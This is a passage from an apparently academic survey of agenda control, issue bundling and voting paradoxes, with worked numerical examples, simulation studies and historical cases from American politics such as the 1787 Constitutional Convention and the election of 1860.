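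With one issue, the median voter limits the setter. Suppose Farah, Gil and Hana are again deciding only how much to spend on roads, and a chair who wants 7 million makes all the proposals. From a default of 4 million she can get almost 6 million, because Gil, whose ideal is 5, likes 6 as much as 4. She can't go further in later rounds, since everything between Gil's ideal and hers is a sticking point.

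Even with two issues, the chair may be unable to get a plan she prefers. In this example, the local share of contracts is again the second issue, and the voters have the same ideal points as before: (2,8), (5,2) and (8,8). The current plan is again (5,2). The chair, Ines, has no vote and wants (5,1), a slightly smaller local share. Gil's ideal point is the current plan, so he will oppose any change. Farah and Hana could outvote him, but any plan they both prefer has a larger local share, so Ines won't propose one and the plan stays at (5,2).

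The *Online Appendix to “Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature”*, by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, uses a similar three-voter case to show that manipulability fails with two issues whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the triangle formed by the voters' ideal points. Ines's point lies just below the triangle, so there are sticking points along the line between her point and the nearest voter's, and bargaining that starts elsewhere can end on that line.

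A third issue is how long road builders must guarantee their work, which is currently five years. Ines, Farah and Hana are content with that, while Gil wants eight. If the guarantee were decided separately, it would stay at five years because Gil is outnumbered. But Ines announces that spending, the local share and the guarantee will be decided together. If a year of guarantee matters as much to everyone as a million in spending or a tenth of the contracts, the distances are as follows.

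| Plan | Farah (2,8,5) | Gil (5,2,8) | Hana (8,8,5) | Ines (5,1,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan (5,2,5) | 6.71 | 3.00 | 6.71 | 1.00 |
| A first proposal (4.5,1.8,5.1) | 6.69 | 2.95 | 7.12 | 0.95 |
| Ines's ideal (5,1,5) | 7.62 | 3.16 | 7.62 | 0 |

Ines can now propose (4.5,1.8,5.1). Farah accepts a smaller local share in return for lower spending, and Gil accepts both changes in return for a slightly longer guarantee. Ines can find an improvement of this kind on every plan except her ideal, (5,1,5), so with enough rounds she can bring the final plan as close to that ideal as she likes. All three voters would have preferred to keep the original plan. The guarantee ends up at about five years, where it started, so Gil gains nothing lasting from the extensions that won his vote.

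Ali and colleagues prove this for three or more issues whenever no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in one plane on any three of the issues. Almost every set of ideal points meets this condition. They conclude that a setter who faces a decision on one or two issues gains by linking it to others, even ones on which the default is already her favourite. She gets her way even if the voters' ideal points lie close together and hers lies far away, whereas with a fixed list the result would have stayed near the original default.

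The proof uses the geometry of the previous section. From any plan except her ideal, the setter can consider small changes at right angles to the direction she wants to go, which leave her almost as well off. With two issues, these changes lie along a line, and the current plan may be the median on that line and so beat the alternatives. With three issues, they fill a plane, and some majority nearly always prefers a small move within it. The setter finds such a move and tilts it slightly towards her ideal. If the tilt is small enough, both she and the majority gain.

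The linked issue helps Ines only if people disagree about it. If Gil had also wanted a five-year guarantee, all four ideal points would have lain in one plane, and Ines would have stayed stuck. She also needs enough rounds. One round would take her less than a tenth of the way from the current plan to her ideal, and two rounds about two-fifths. By the theorem, some number of rounds is enough, but that number could be large when each available improvement is small.

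### Adding money to the decision

An agenda setter can use money instead of a third issue, and it usually works faster. Suppose a plan leaves at least one voter with some money that the setter could take away. She can propose taking part of it and sharing it among herself and all the other voters. Everyone except one voter gains, so the proposal can pass under any voting rule that gives no single person a veto. Any decision becomes manipulable once the setter can combine it with such transfers.

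Suppose three voters hold 40, 30 and 20 dollars and the setter holds 10. In each round she proposes to take everything from the richest remaining voter. After three rounds she has all 100 dollars. The two richest voters can foresee this, but rejecting the first proposal won't help them, because the two remaining rounds are enough for her to take both voters' money. They expect to end up with nothing either way, and in this equilibrium indifferent voters vote yes.

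That assumption about ties matters, because Ali and colleagues construct another equilibrium in which indifferent voters vote yes only in the last two rounds, and the setter stops at 80 dollars. When voters treat the same tie the same way in every round, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires at most a two-thirds majority, and five are enough if a proposal needs 80 votes out of 100.

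In the final result the setter pays nobody for support, because the mere possibility of moving money lets her play the voters off against one another. When the decision concerns public projects, she gets every project approved, including those that cost more than they are worth, and the voters pay for all of them.

### What happens without a deadline

All these results assume that everyone knows which round is last. Ali and colleagues compare their model with one in which the setter may keep making proposals until she declines to make one or loses a vote. In that second model, the four-option example ends as follows.

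| Default | One round | Two rounds | Three or more rounds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w | y |
| y | x | w | w | y |
| x | w | w | w | w |

Without a limit on rounds, the voters know that a default of x will lead to w, because the setter can't promise to stop at x. Since a majority prefers y to w, it will refuse to move from y to x. The deadline had let the setter make x final. In general, she does at least as well with a few rounds as with one, and at least as well with one as with no limit.

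Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, give a simpler illustration. Three players divide ten dollars in whole dollars. One of them makes all the proposals and also votes. The default gives the proposer 3, the second player 3 and the third player 4. If there is only one vote, the proposer suggests 7, 3 and 0, and the second player, who loses nothing, agrees. If the proposer is very likely to get another turn, the second player refuses, because once the third player has nothing to lose, the proposer could win that player's vote for taking all ten dollars. The second player therefore protects the third, and the result is 4, 3 and 3.

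If the same players have exactly two rounds, the proposer takes everything. The third player expects to end with nothing whatever happens, so has no reason to reject a split of 7, 3 and 0 in the first round. Accepting that split lets the proposer take the second player's 3 dollars in the second round. Diermeier and Fong conclude that a proposer would like to give up the power to reopen a decision. They also say that indivisible dollars are critical to their main results.

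Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, studied open-ended bargaining, in which a committee stops when nobody is able or willing to change the default. Such bargaining is common in some places; they cite evidence that the European Union's Council of Ministers takes more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote. In their model, having the right to make proposals can leave a player worse off.

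Budgets, by contrast, have deadlines. Ali and colleagues think that many decisions do, and that the setter needs only modest notice of the deadline. Where none exists, she has a reason to invent one, by creating a sense of crisis or by tying her issue to something that can't wait, such as raising the limit on government debt. Linking issues can therefore give her a deadline as well as another dimension.

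### Who makes the proposals, and what people know

Sharing the right to propose does not always protect voters. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, models a process in which people take turns making proposals, and each proposal that passes replaces the last one that did. When the decision is mainly about who gets what, and enough people have a turn, the last proposer is effectively a dictator.

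Choosing proposers at random may work better. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2026) studies a large electorate with single-peaked preferences on one issue. Before the last round, most proposers do best to suggest the median voter's ideal point, even if their own is some way from it. A more partisan proposal might let the next proposer, who could come from the other side, pull the result past the median. Two rounds are enough to reach the Condorcet winner if the median and the average voter are close together. This is encouraging for citizens' assemblies, one use that Gersbach and Valkanova suggest. But a permanent setter is also weakest when there is only one issue, so the finding doesn't show that random proposers would stop someone like Ines from exploiting a third issue.

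The setter also needs to know what people want. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) assume in their slides *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that everyone knows everyone's preferences. Evdokimov (2024) relaxes this assumption in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, which uses a related model where a setter keeps making proposals until the voters accept one. Each voter has private information about facts that partly determine the voters' preferences. When the voters' information is equally precise and nearly perfect, a very patient setter can do as well as if she knew everything. When one voter is much better informed than the rest, her power depends on how much the voters' preferences differ. Requiring more votes to pass a proposal can even help the setter extract more.

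Voters also need to know how later votes will go. In the four-option example, voter 1 helps his worst option beat his best one, which makes sense only if he is sure of the outcomes of two later votes. If he were unsure, he might well vote for z and upset the setter's plan. Ali and colleagues show that the setter often gets her way both when all voters look ahead and when none do, but they leave open what happens when voters look only part of the way ahead.

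## Mathematics and simulation: bundling and splitting issues

An agenda setter who can put several issues into one yes-or-no vote may not need a long series of proposals or a known deadline. People vote for a bundle if it gives them more of what they want than what they don't want. A majority can therefore support a bundle even though majorities oppose most of its parts.

### Popular bundles with unpopular parts

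*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) begins with five voters and three issues. The issues matter equally, so a voter supports a bundle of all three if they favour at least two.

| Voter | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | For | For | For |
| 2 | For | Against | For | For |
| 3 | For | For | Against | For |
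| 4 | For | Against | Against | Against |
| 5 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Result | 4–1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–2 |

The bundle passes 3–2, but in separate votes B and C would both fail. Voters 2 and 3 each accept one thing they oppose in order to get two things they want.

Whether the group has done badly depends on the measure, and Jones and colleagues use two. Their *utility score* is based on every voter's opinion on every issue. It is the number of opinions the result satisfies minus the number it goes against, divided by the total. Passing the bundle satisfies eight opinions and goes against seven, so it scores 1/15. Their *issue score* is the number of issues decided as a majority wants minus the number decided the other way, divided by the number of issues. Passing the bundle follows the majority on one issue and overrules it on two, so it scores (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

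A rejected bundle can be just as misleading. In another of their examples, seven voters face nine issues. Nobody favours two of the issues, and four of the seven voters favour each of the others. Every voter favours exactly four of the nine issues, so all seven reject the bundle, and seven popular proposals fail along with the two unpopular ones. With seven voters and nine issues, a unanimous rejection can't defeat more than seven popular proposals, because each voter favours at most four issues. That makes at most 28 favourable opinions, and each majority needs four. The issue score is −5/9, but the utility score is +1/9, because the seven popular proposals have majorities of only one vote while opposition to the other two is unanimous.

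Jones and colleagues built this example with the techniques politicians use to draw electoral districts in their own favour. A mapmaker *cracks* the other party's supporters by spreading them over many districts where they just fall short, and *packs* others into a few districts where they win by far more than they need. In the bundle, each voter is like a district, and the voter's opinions on the nine issues are like its residents. Every voter has four favourable opinions, one short of a majority, so all 28 are wasted. Unlike a mapmaker, who can move residents between districts by redrawing boundaries, an agenda setter can't move opinions between voters and can only choose which issues to bundle.

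### The Ostrogorski and Anscombe paradoxes

Theorists had described similar results decades earlier. In the *Ostrogorski paradox*, which Rae and Daudt named in 1976 after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski, a majority of voters supports a party even though a majority disagrees with it on most issues. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives this as the paradox's simplest form. The five voters above produce the paradox if one party promises A, B and C and the other promises none of them. The first party wins 3–2, although majorities oppose two of its three promises.

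The *Anscombe paradox*, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, occurs when the majority wins separate votes on each issue but most voters lose on most issues. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three proposals. Two voters favour all three proposals. The other three each favour only one, and no two of them favour the same one. Every proposal passes 3–2, but those three voters each lose on two of the three, and they would reject the whole package 3–2 if it were then put to a vote.

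Large majorities prevent this. If most voters lose on most issues, more than half of the voters each cast more than half of their votes for the losing side, so losing votes make up more than a quarter of the total. That can't happen if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the vote. Carl Wagner proved this "rule of three-fourths" in 1983, and Baharav and colleagues extended it to issues of unequal importance. When majorities are that large, an agenda setter also can't reverse every decision by bundling the issues, though she could still attach one unpopular proposal to several popular ones.

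When majorities are narrower, group size offers little protection. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), Deb and Kelsey showed that the Anscombe paradox is always possible unless the number of voters or the number of issues is small. Some scholars have dismissed such paradoxes as trivial or extremely unlikely. Jones and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often these paradoxes arise by chance and how often someone could produce them deliberately.

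### Random bundles

Jones and colleagues generated voters in two ways. In the simpler model, a coin toss decides each voter's opinion on each issue. In the other, like the spatial models in earlier sections, every voter has an ideal point in a two-dimensional space, and every issue has a "yes" point and a "no" point. A voter favours "yes" if that point is nearer to their ideal point, so voters with similar ideal points agree on almost every issue.

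Random bundles turned out to be slightly beneficial on average, in both models and on both scores. For n voters, m issues and fair coin tosses, the expected utility score is approximately

2 / (π√(nm)).

The formula comes from two surpluses. In the vote on the bundle, the winning side has on average about √(2n/π) more voters than the losing side, and the remaining voters cancel out. Each of these surplus voters likes the result on about √(2m/π) more issues than they dislike it on. Multiplying the two surpluses and dividing by the nm opinions gives the formula. With 101 voters and 101 issues, about eight surplus voters have about eight surplus issues each, which makes 64 opinions out of 10,201, a score of about 0.006. By the same approximation, separate votes on all 101 issues would score about 0.08, nearly thirteen times as much.

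Bundles score higher when people agree more. If each opinion has a 60% chance of being favourable, the expected score for a large group is about 0.2, because nearly every issue would pass separately. Splitting a bundle at random into k parts also helps, with diminishing returns. It multiplies the expected score by about √k, so four smaller bundles score about twice as high as one large one. A group short of time therefore loses something by bundling at random, but has no particular reason to worry about it.

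### Bundles chosen by a hostile agenda setter

Jones and colleagues then imagined an agenda setter who has no vote, knows every opinion and wants the minority position on every issue. She must put every issue to a vote but can bundle them as she likes. They generated groups by coin toss, gave them 13 issues, and searched every way of dividing the issues into bundles of odd size, which avoids ties. Most divisions had positive issue scores. But almost every group had at least one division that went against the majority on more than two-thirds of the issues, and in the most extreme case the setter got her way on 12 of the 13.

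Preferences generated by coin tosses don't reflect parties or ideologies, so Jones and colleagues repeated the search with answers from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters. They used 11 questions on subjects such as immigration, gun control, taxes on millionaires and health spending, and drew 1,000 imaginary committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and eleven others. In every committee, some division of the issues produced a negative issue score. The setter usually defeated the majority on seven or eight of the eleven issues. In one committee she defeated it on every issue except free trade agreements.

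Two choices about the data limit this test. Jones and colleagues dropped every respondent who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which left 844 of the 8,280. To keep the search manageable, they also dropped the four issues with the most agreement, including background checks for gun buyers and vaccine requirements in schools. Large majorities are harder to reverse, so a setter facing all 15 issues would probably have won a smaller share of them.

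The study shows that vulnerable groups are common, but not how often anyone exploits them. Jones and colleagues go further, claiming that a high proportion of existing law would lack majority support if divided into its parts, which would require evidence about how real bills are put together. In *Why Trump’s ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Is Bad for Democracy*, Jones and Christakis (2025) applied the same modelling to a plan to combine immigration, energy and tax measures in one bill.

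### Knowledge, equal weights and sincere voting

The hostile setter needs accurate information because her margins can be very small. In the example with nine issues, every voter is one opinion short of supporting the bundle. If the setter misjudges a single opinion for each of four voters, the bundle passes 4–3, and all seven popular proposals pass with it. Jones and colleagues think the chair of a congressional committee probably knows a great deal about its members' preferences, but they didn't test how well a setter would do with partial knowledge. She would also need a new division for each group.

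Their model gives every issue equal weight, which rules out voters who care mainly about one issue. If voter 2 in the first table cared more about B than about A and C together, he would vote against the bundle and it would fail 3–2. Unequal weights can also take results further from the majority's position on each issue. Baharav and colleagues found that when all voters weigh the issues in the same way, some package always at least ties with its exact opposite and agrees with the majority on issues carrying more than half the total weight. Such a package may not exist when voters fall into even two groups with different weights.

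Sincere voting is a less restrictive assumption here than it was for killer amendments. Gil could save a bill by voting against an amendment he liked, because the first vote determined what the second would be about. But if preferences are separable and the bundles are already fixed, the vote on one bundle changes nothing about the others. A sophisticated voter then does best to support each bundle they prefer to the status quo, as a sincere voter would.

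Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, confirmed this in a model where voters look ahead and care more about some policies than others. Their setter can also cut a policy into pieces before bundling it. She wants to pass three policies, and each full policy is worth the following amounts to three voters.

| | Education | Gun control | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 |
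| Voter 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Voter 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 |

Each policy fails 2–1 by itself. A single bill containing all three fails unanimously, because everyone would lose 1. A bill with two of them passes, but the third must then be voted on alone, and it fails. So the setter cuts each policy in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different policies. Voters 1 and 2 each gain 0.5 from the bill with half of education and half of gun control, so they pass it. A different pair of voters passes each of the other two bills. The entire programme is now law, and each voter has gained 0.5 twice and lost 2 once, for a total loss of 1.

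All the voters would benefit from a pact to reject every bill, but each bill gives two of them a reason to break it. Câmara and Eguia show that if all voters rank the policies in the same order, limiting the setter to a single bill leaves every voter at least as well off. One large bill can therefore protect voters from a setter who would otherwise build a different majority for each of several small ones. She can do this only with policies that she can divide, such as spending programmes, not with a choice like whether to abolish the death penalty.

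### Division of the question

Voters are safer if they control the splitting themselves, and many assemblies have a rule for this called *division of the question*. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of procedure, a motion that contains independent resolutions on different subjects must be split if a single member asks. In the library committee, the fifth member could use this rule to defeat the children's room and the archive.

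Kadane (1972), in *On division of the question*, analyzed the rule's effects when preferences are separable and voting is sincere. The majority package combines the majority's position on each issue (or the median position, if there are more than two options). If any package beats all others, it is this one. Otherwise the majority package belongs to a majority cycle, and another package may defeat it, as in the Anscombe paradox. If the chair automatically divides every amendment, so that members vote separately on each issue it would change, every attempt to amend the majority package fails, and some series of successful amendments leads to it from any other starting motion. Like Shepsle's rule of deciding one dimension at a time, automatic division produces stability by preventing votes on package deals.

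A stable result can leave every voter worse off. In Kadane's own counterexample, three proposals each take a dollar from one of three voters and give thirty cents to each of the other two. Each proposal passes 2–1, and together they cost every voter forty cents. All three voters would support an amendment to scrap all three proposals, and none would ask to divide it. If the chair divides it anyway, each part of the amendment fails 2–1.

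Kadane also compared how new state constitutions fared with American voters between 1967 and 1969. Five states submitted theirs as a single package, and all five failed. Four others divided theirs into a total of 37 parts, of which 35 passed. He suggests that each reform had a few vehement opponents, who together could defeat a single package but not the separate parts. This explanation requires voters to weight issues unequally, so that they would reject a whole package over one clause they disliked. The comparison is suggestive, but the states may also have differed in how popular their reforms were.

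Splitting a bundle into smaller bundles, rather than into single issues, can make the outcome worse. A well-meaning chair might put all the popular issues in one bundle and all the unpopular ones in another. Jones and colleagues constructed a case with 13 voters and 21 issues in which the bundle of 11 popular issues fails 11–2 and the bundle of 10 unpopular ones passes 10–3, so the group decides every issue against the majority's preference. In another example, the group rejects a bundle 6–1 but passes both parts of it 4–3. Three voters like most of one part, three like most of the other, and the seventh likes everything. Such complete reversals occurred in roughly 3% to 9% of simulated groups when Jones and colleagues divided a bundle in two at random.

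### When the right answer on one issue depends on another

Complete splitting has a different weakness when preferences are not separable. Suppose a town votes separately on a swimming pool, a theatre and a skate park, and can afford two of them. Its three voters agree that building all three would ruin the town, and each would rather build nothing than do that.

| Voter | Favourite combination | Pool | Theatre | Skate park |
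|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool and theatre | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Pool and skate park | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Theatre and skate park | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 |

If each voter votes for the parts of their favourite combination, all three projects pass, and the town gets the outcome everybody likes least. A single vote on building all three would have failed unanimously.

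Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that separate votes can lead to such an outcome, or to a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to every other option in a two-way vote. Voting on one issue at a time and announcing each result prevents both outcomes. In the town, if the pool and the theatre have already passed, all three voters will reject the skate park. Trading votes also prevents both outcomes. Lacy and Niou point out that legislatures can use these two methods more easily than the public can in a referendum, where people decide everything on one ballot.

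The town's vote also illustrates the *paradox of multiple elections*, in which the winning combination is one that few people, or none, voted for. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, looked for it among about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters decided 28 state propositions in 1990. No ballot matched the winning combination, which is unsurprising because 28 yes-or-no questions have 268 million possible combinations of answers. The result for three environmental bond issues is more telling, because the county approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen. About 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. Brams and colleagues caution that the ballots show only each voter's choices, so they don't prove that voters were unhappy with the result. Someone who voted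 for all three might have been content with two.

How often splitting misleads in this way depends on how common non-separable preferences are. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, report a 2004 survey in which Americans gave their view on one issue, then gave it again supposing that a second issue had been decided one way or the other. About 54% changed their answer on taxes depending on the outcome for education spending. About 25% changed their answer on immigration depending on the outcome for national health insurance, but only 3% changed their answer on background checks for gun owners depending on the outcome for an assault weapons ban. On six of the twelve issues, at least a fifth of respondents had non-separable preferences. The survey may have missed many connections, since it paired each issue with only one other. Jones and colleagues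 are probably right that most preferences are separable, but taxes and spending are an important exception because many large bills combine them.

Non-separable preferences also help a losing candidate who wants to add an issue. Lacy and Niou consider two candidates whose positions on an old issue are fixed, with one of them ahead. If the loser raises a new issue, the leader can copy the loser's position on it. When every voter's preferences are separable, the new issue then makes no difference and the leader keeps her majority. But suppose the leader has promised low taxes and the loser has promised high taxes. The loser then promises much better schools as well. Some voters want low taxes unless the money would go to schools. If the leader copies the promise about schools, those voters will still prefer the rival who would raise the money to pay for it. The loser can therefore win with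 a new issue that the leader is free to copy, but only if some voters connect it with the old one.

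## Historical cases: winning by adding an issue or an option

Riker's main evidence that losers can win by adding an issue or an option is a set of stories from political history. Four of the best known come from the United States. Readers can follow one of them almost vote by vote in the records of the Constitutional Convention, but the others depend more on guesses about what people wanted.

### Choosing the president in 1787

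The Convention met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787, and each state's delegation had one vote. Virginia's delegates proposed at the start that the national legislature should choose the president. Riker attributes the proposal's popularity to its supporters' low opinion of the state legislatures, which they thought reckless and unjust. They wanted a national government that owed those legislatures nothing. A rival group shared this low opinion but thought the main problem was that nothing restrained the state legislatures. They expected a president chosen by the national legislature to be too weak to restrain it. Riker calls them separationists, because they wanted to keep the executive and the legislature separate. Their leaders were James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, where nothing effectively checked the single-chamber legislature. Morris declared that "of all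 possible modes of appointment that by the Legislature is the worst". James Madison of Virginia joined them in July.

Without their efforts, legislative election would almost certainly have won, since the Convention adopted it three times. The separationists would have preferred popular election, but at most 20 of the 42 or so delegates then in Philadelphia supported any form of it, and its firm opponents controlled at least six of the eleven delegations. Some opponents thought ordinary people could not judge the candidates. Madison argued for popular election but admitted that it would reduce the southern states' influence because their enslaved people could not vote.

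| Date | Proposal | Delegations for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Legislature chooses | 8–2 |
| 17 July | Citizens choose directly | 1–9 |
| 17 July | Legislature chooses | Unanimous |
| 19 July | Electors named by state legislatures | 6–3, one divided |
| 24 July | Return to choice by the legislature | 7–4 |
| 24 August | Both houses vote together | 7–4 |
| 24 August | Electors, method unspecified | 4–4, two divided |
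| 5 September | Return to choice by the legislature | 2–8, one divided |
| 6 September | Electoral college | 9–2 |

The separationists could not win with their own proposal, so they added a problem to their opponents' plan. That plan gave the president a single seven-year term, so he would have no reason to court legislators for a second one. On 17 July William Houstoun of Georgia, seconded by Morris, got the Convention to postpone deciding the length of the term. He then moved to let presidents serve again, and won 6–4. Next James McClurg of Virginia, again seconded by Morris, proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", which meant for life.

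McClurg's motion lost 4–6, but the order of the motions still affected the outcome. Riker thinks the delegates would have kept the ban on a second term if they had settled on seven years first. With the ban gone, legislative election seemed to lead either to a president who was always bargaining with legislators to keep his job, which the delegates called "intrigue", or to something close to a king. Madison noted at the time that many of those voting for life tenure probably did so to alarm the supporters of legislative election. He later estimated that three or four really wanted it. At least ten delegates must have voted for life tenure for it to carry four states, so at least six voted against their own preferences.

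Two days later the Convention reopened the whole question. From then on, most delegates would accept election by the legislature only if the president were limited to a single term. They rejected a ban on second terms 2–8 just after adopting electors on 19 July, then restored the ban 7–3 after returning to election by the legislature. This link mattered to New Englanders such as Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who thought a good president deserved re-election. By September Sherman was defending the electoral college as a way to get rid of the ban.

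Sherman's case mixes heresthetics with persuasion. He had always wanted presidents to be able to serve again, and the separationists used that wish to turn him against legislative election. But in June he had called an executive independent of the legislature "the very essence of tyranny", and by September he wanted one. Riker describes the change as a remarkable instance of persuasion.

The separationists also needed allies. On 16 July the small states had won equal representation in the Senate, after a bitter fight with Pennsylvania and Virginia. Three days later Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed that state legislatures name the electors, with one for each of the smallest states and only three for each of the largest. Pennsylvania and Virginia backed him, and the motion passed. Five days later, after delegates from distant states complained about the cost of sending electors to the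 capital, the Convention returned to having the national legislature choose the executive.

On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported legislative election, made the mistake of proposing that the two houses choose the president in a joint vote, in which the larger House would outvote the Senate. His motion passed, but it revived the small states' grievance. Morris immediately moved for electors chosen by the people and lost 5–6. He then moved for electors without specifying who would choose them, and the vote was tied. The Convention postponed the matter and later gave it to a committee with one member from each state. Most of its members, including Morris and Madison, were separationists or their allies.

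The committee invented the electoral college, which had something for every group that disliked legislative election:

- Electors would meet in their own states, which saved distant states the journey.
- Each state legislature would decide how to choose its electors, so a state could hold a popular vote.
- Each state would have as many electors as it had senators and representatives combined, which favoured small states.
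- The Senate would choose only if no candidate won a majority of the electors.

Delegates disagreed about whether the Senate would end up choosing the president nearly every time or only rarely. Riker notes that most of them predicted whatever suited their own side. Rutledge tried to bring back election by the legislature, but only the two Carolinas voted for it. The delegates made one substantial change on the floor, moving the backup choice from the Senate to the House, where each state would have one vote.

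Riker argued that Rutledge's motion had created a majority cycle. Electors had lost to legislative election in July, legislative election by separate houses lost to election by joint vote in August, and the joint vote failed to beat electors. The delegates did deadlock, but a cycle is doubtful because it requires three wins and the last vote was a tie. The votes were also a month apart. In the meantime, McClurg had gone home, Virginia's swing voter had changed sides more than once, and "electors" no longer meant those in Ellsworth's plan.

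Morris's role is also uncertain. Riker suspected "without chance of verification" that Morris planned the July motions. He also inferred that Morris put together the committee's compromise, partly because Morris defended it so sharply when Wilson criticised it. The sequence of proposals is much better documented. The winning option did not exist in June, and it won largely because it satisfied concerns the delegates already had. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the power of a new option than for the power of a new issue.

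### The DePew amendment

State legislatures chose United States senators until 1913. Reformers wanted voters to choose them, which required a constitutional amendment and so a two-thirds majority in each house of Congress. In 1902 Chauncey DePew, a Republican senator from New York, proposed adding federal control of the elections. Southern Democrats were among the reform's supporters, but federal control threatened their states' efforts to keep black citizens from voting. Riker thought the reform would have gone ahead without DePew's proposal. On his account, DePew deliberately created a cycle by bringing in race, and so blocked direct election for nine years. Riker believed opponents of a school aid bill also deliberately created a cycle this way, with the Powell Amendment of 1956.

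The decisive votes came in 1911. By then, according to the National Archives' *Substitute Amendment to House Joint Resolution 39, May 15, 1911*, the House had passed versions with the opposite kind of "race rider", which gave the states complete control to stop the federal government from acting against racial discrimination. A proposal for direct election failed in the Senate early that year. Later that year, Senator Joseph Bristow of Kansas offered a substitute without the House's rider. The Senate narrowly adopted it and then passed the amendment, which the House accepted in 1912.

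In *Assuming irrational actors*, Mackie (2003) counts 11 errors of fact and interpretation in Riker's account. He finds no cycle in 1911 and concludes that there was none in 1902. In his view, direct election failed early in 1911 because neither version had enough votes, and passed later that year because newly elected senators supported it.

The absence of a cycle would not clear DePew, because an amendment can kill a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose there are 90 senators, so the proposal needs 60 votes. Fifty northern reformers want direct election in any form but prefer it with federal control. Twenty southern reformers want it only without federal control, and twenty senators oppose it altogether. The original proposal would pass with 70 votes. But the fifty northerners can add federal control by themselves, and the amended proposal then gets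 only 50 votes. It fails even though it is the Condorcet winner, beating both the original and the status quo by a majority.

Mackie's vote count is the more damaging objection. If the version without DePew's addition never had the support of two-thirds of the Senate, his addition did not stop it from passing. But inferring what senators wanted in 1902 from votes in 1911 is risky, for both Mackie and Riker, because the Senate's membership changed in between.

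### Senator Magnuson and the nerve gas

In 1970 the Defense Department planned to move nerve gas from Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American control, through the state of Washington to a depot in Oregon. Senator Warren Magnuson, a Democrat, set out to stop the shipment. Local safety was a weak argument because the gas had to go somewhere, and most senators could be glad it was not coming to their own states.

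Magnuson added an issue that concerned the whole Senate. The Senate had already insisted that the President obtain its consent before changing the status of Okinawa. Magnuson presented the shipment as a step towards returning the island to Japan without that consent. According to Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), senators who cared little about the Pacific Northwest then voted to protect their own powers, and Magnuson won.

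Magnuson gave senators a new reason to oppose the shipment, but their options were still to allow it or block it. This makes his success harder to verify than the separationists', because a roll call records votes but not reasons. Some of his supporters may have been defending the Senate, but others may have feared nerve gas, disliked the President's foreign policy or owed Magnuson a favour. To isolate the effect of his argument, we would need to know how the same senators would have voted if he had talked only about safety.

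### Slavery and the Democrats, 1846–1860

Riker's most ambitious claim was that losing politicians used the issue of slavery to break up the majority party before the Civil War. As Mackie summarises the theory, Democrats and Whigs in the early nineteenth century competed mainly over economic questions. The Democrats represented farming interests and the Whigs commercial ones, and both parties had northern and southern members. Democratic leaders had kept slavery out of this competition through the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which limited where slavery could spread. The northern Whigs usually lost, so they looked for an issue that would divide northern Democrats from southern ones.

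Riker saw their first attempt in 1846, during the war with Mexico. President Polk, a Democrat, asked Congress for emergency money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico. Riker believed that the House preferred granting the money to doing nothing. On 8 August David Wilmot, a first-term Democrat from Pennsylvania, moved to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico. The House adopted this *Wilmot Proviso*, but neither the money nor the ban became law that session. Riker claimed that the House liked this outcome least, and that the money alone, the money with the ban, and the status quo formed a majority cycle.

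Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, replies that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record and that correcting the error removes the cycle. He blames the first failure on "mischiefs and blunders". The proviso also fits badly with the idea of a Whig plot, because Northern Democrats proposed it and, as the historian Michael Holt writes in *Politics, Patronage, and Public Policy*, it immediately polarised both parties. The Compromise of 1850 quietened the quarrel for a few years, but the Whigs still fell apart before the Democrats did.

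In 1860 the Republicans, a new northern party formed to oppose the spread of slavery, nominated Abraham Lincoln for president. The Democrats split, with Stephen Douglas running as the northern candidate and John Breckinridge as the southern one. John Bell's Constitutional Union party tried to avoid the issue. The first two columns of figures below show the results, taken from Texas Politics, an educational site at the University of Texas. The last column is calculated from estimates of how voters ranked all four candidates. These estimates come from Tabarrok and Spector (1999), *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, as reprinted in Ratliff (2016), *1860 Presidential Election*.

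| Candidate | Popular vote | Electoral votes | Estimated vote against Douglas alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 39.8% | 180 | 42% |
| Douglas | 29.5% | 12 | – |
| Breckinridge | 18.1% | 72 | 21% |
| Bell | 12.6% | 39 | 42% |

In Riker's own earlier estimates, the three leading candidates formed a cycle, and different voting rules produced different winners. He took this as proof that even a momentous election can have an arbitrary result. Tabarrok and Spector's figures contain no cycle. Douglas beats each rival comfortably, Bell narrowly beats Lincoln, and all three beat Breckinridge.

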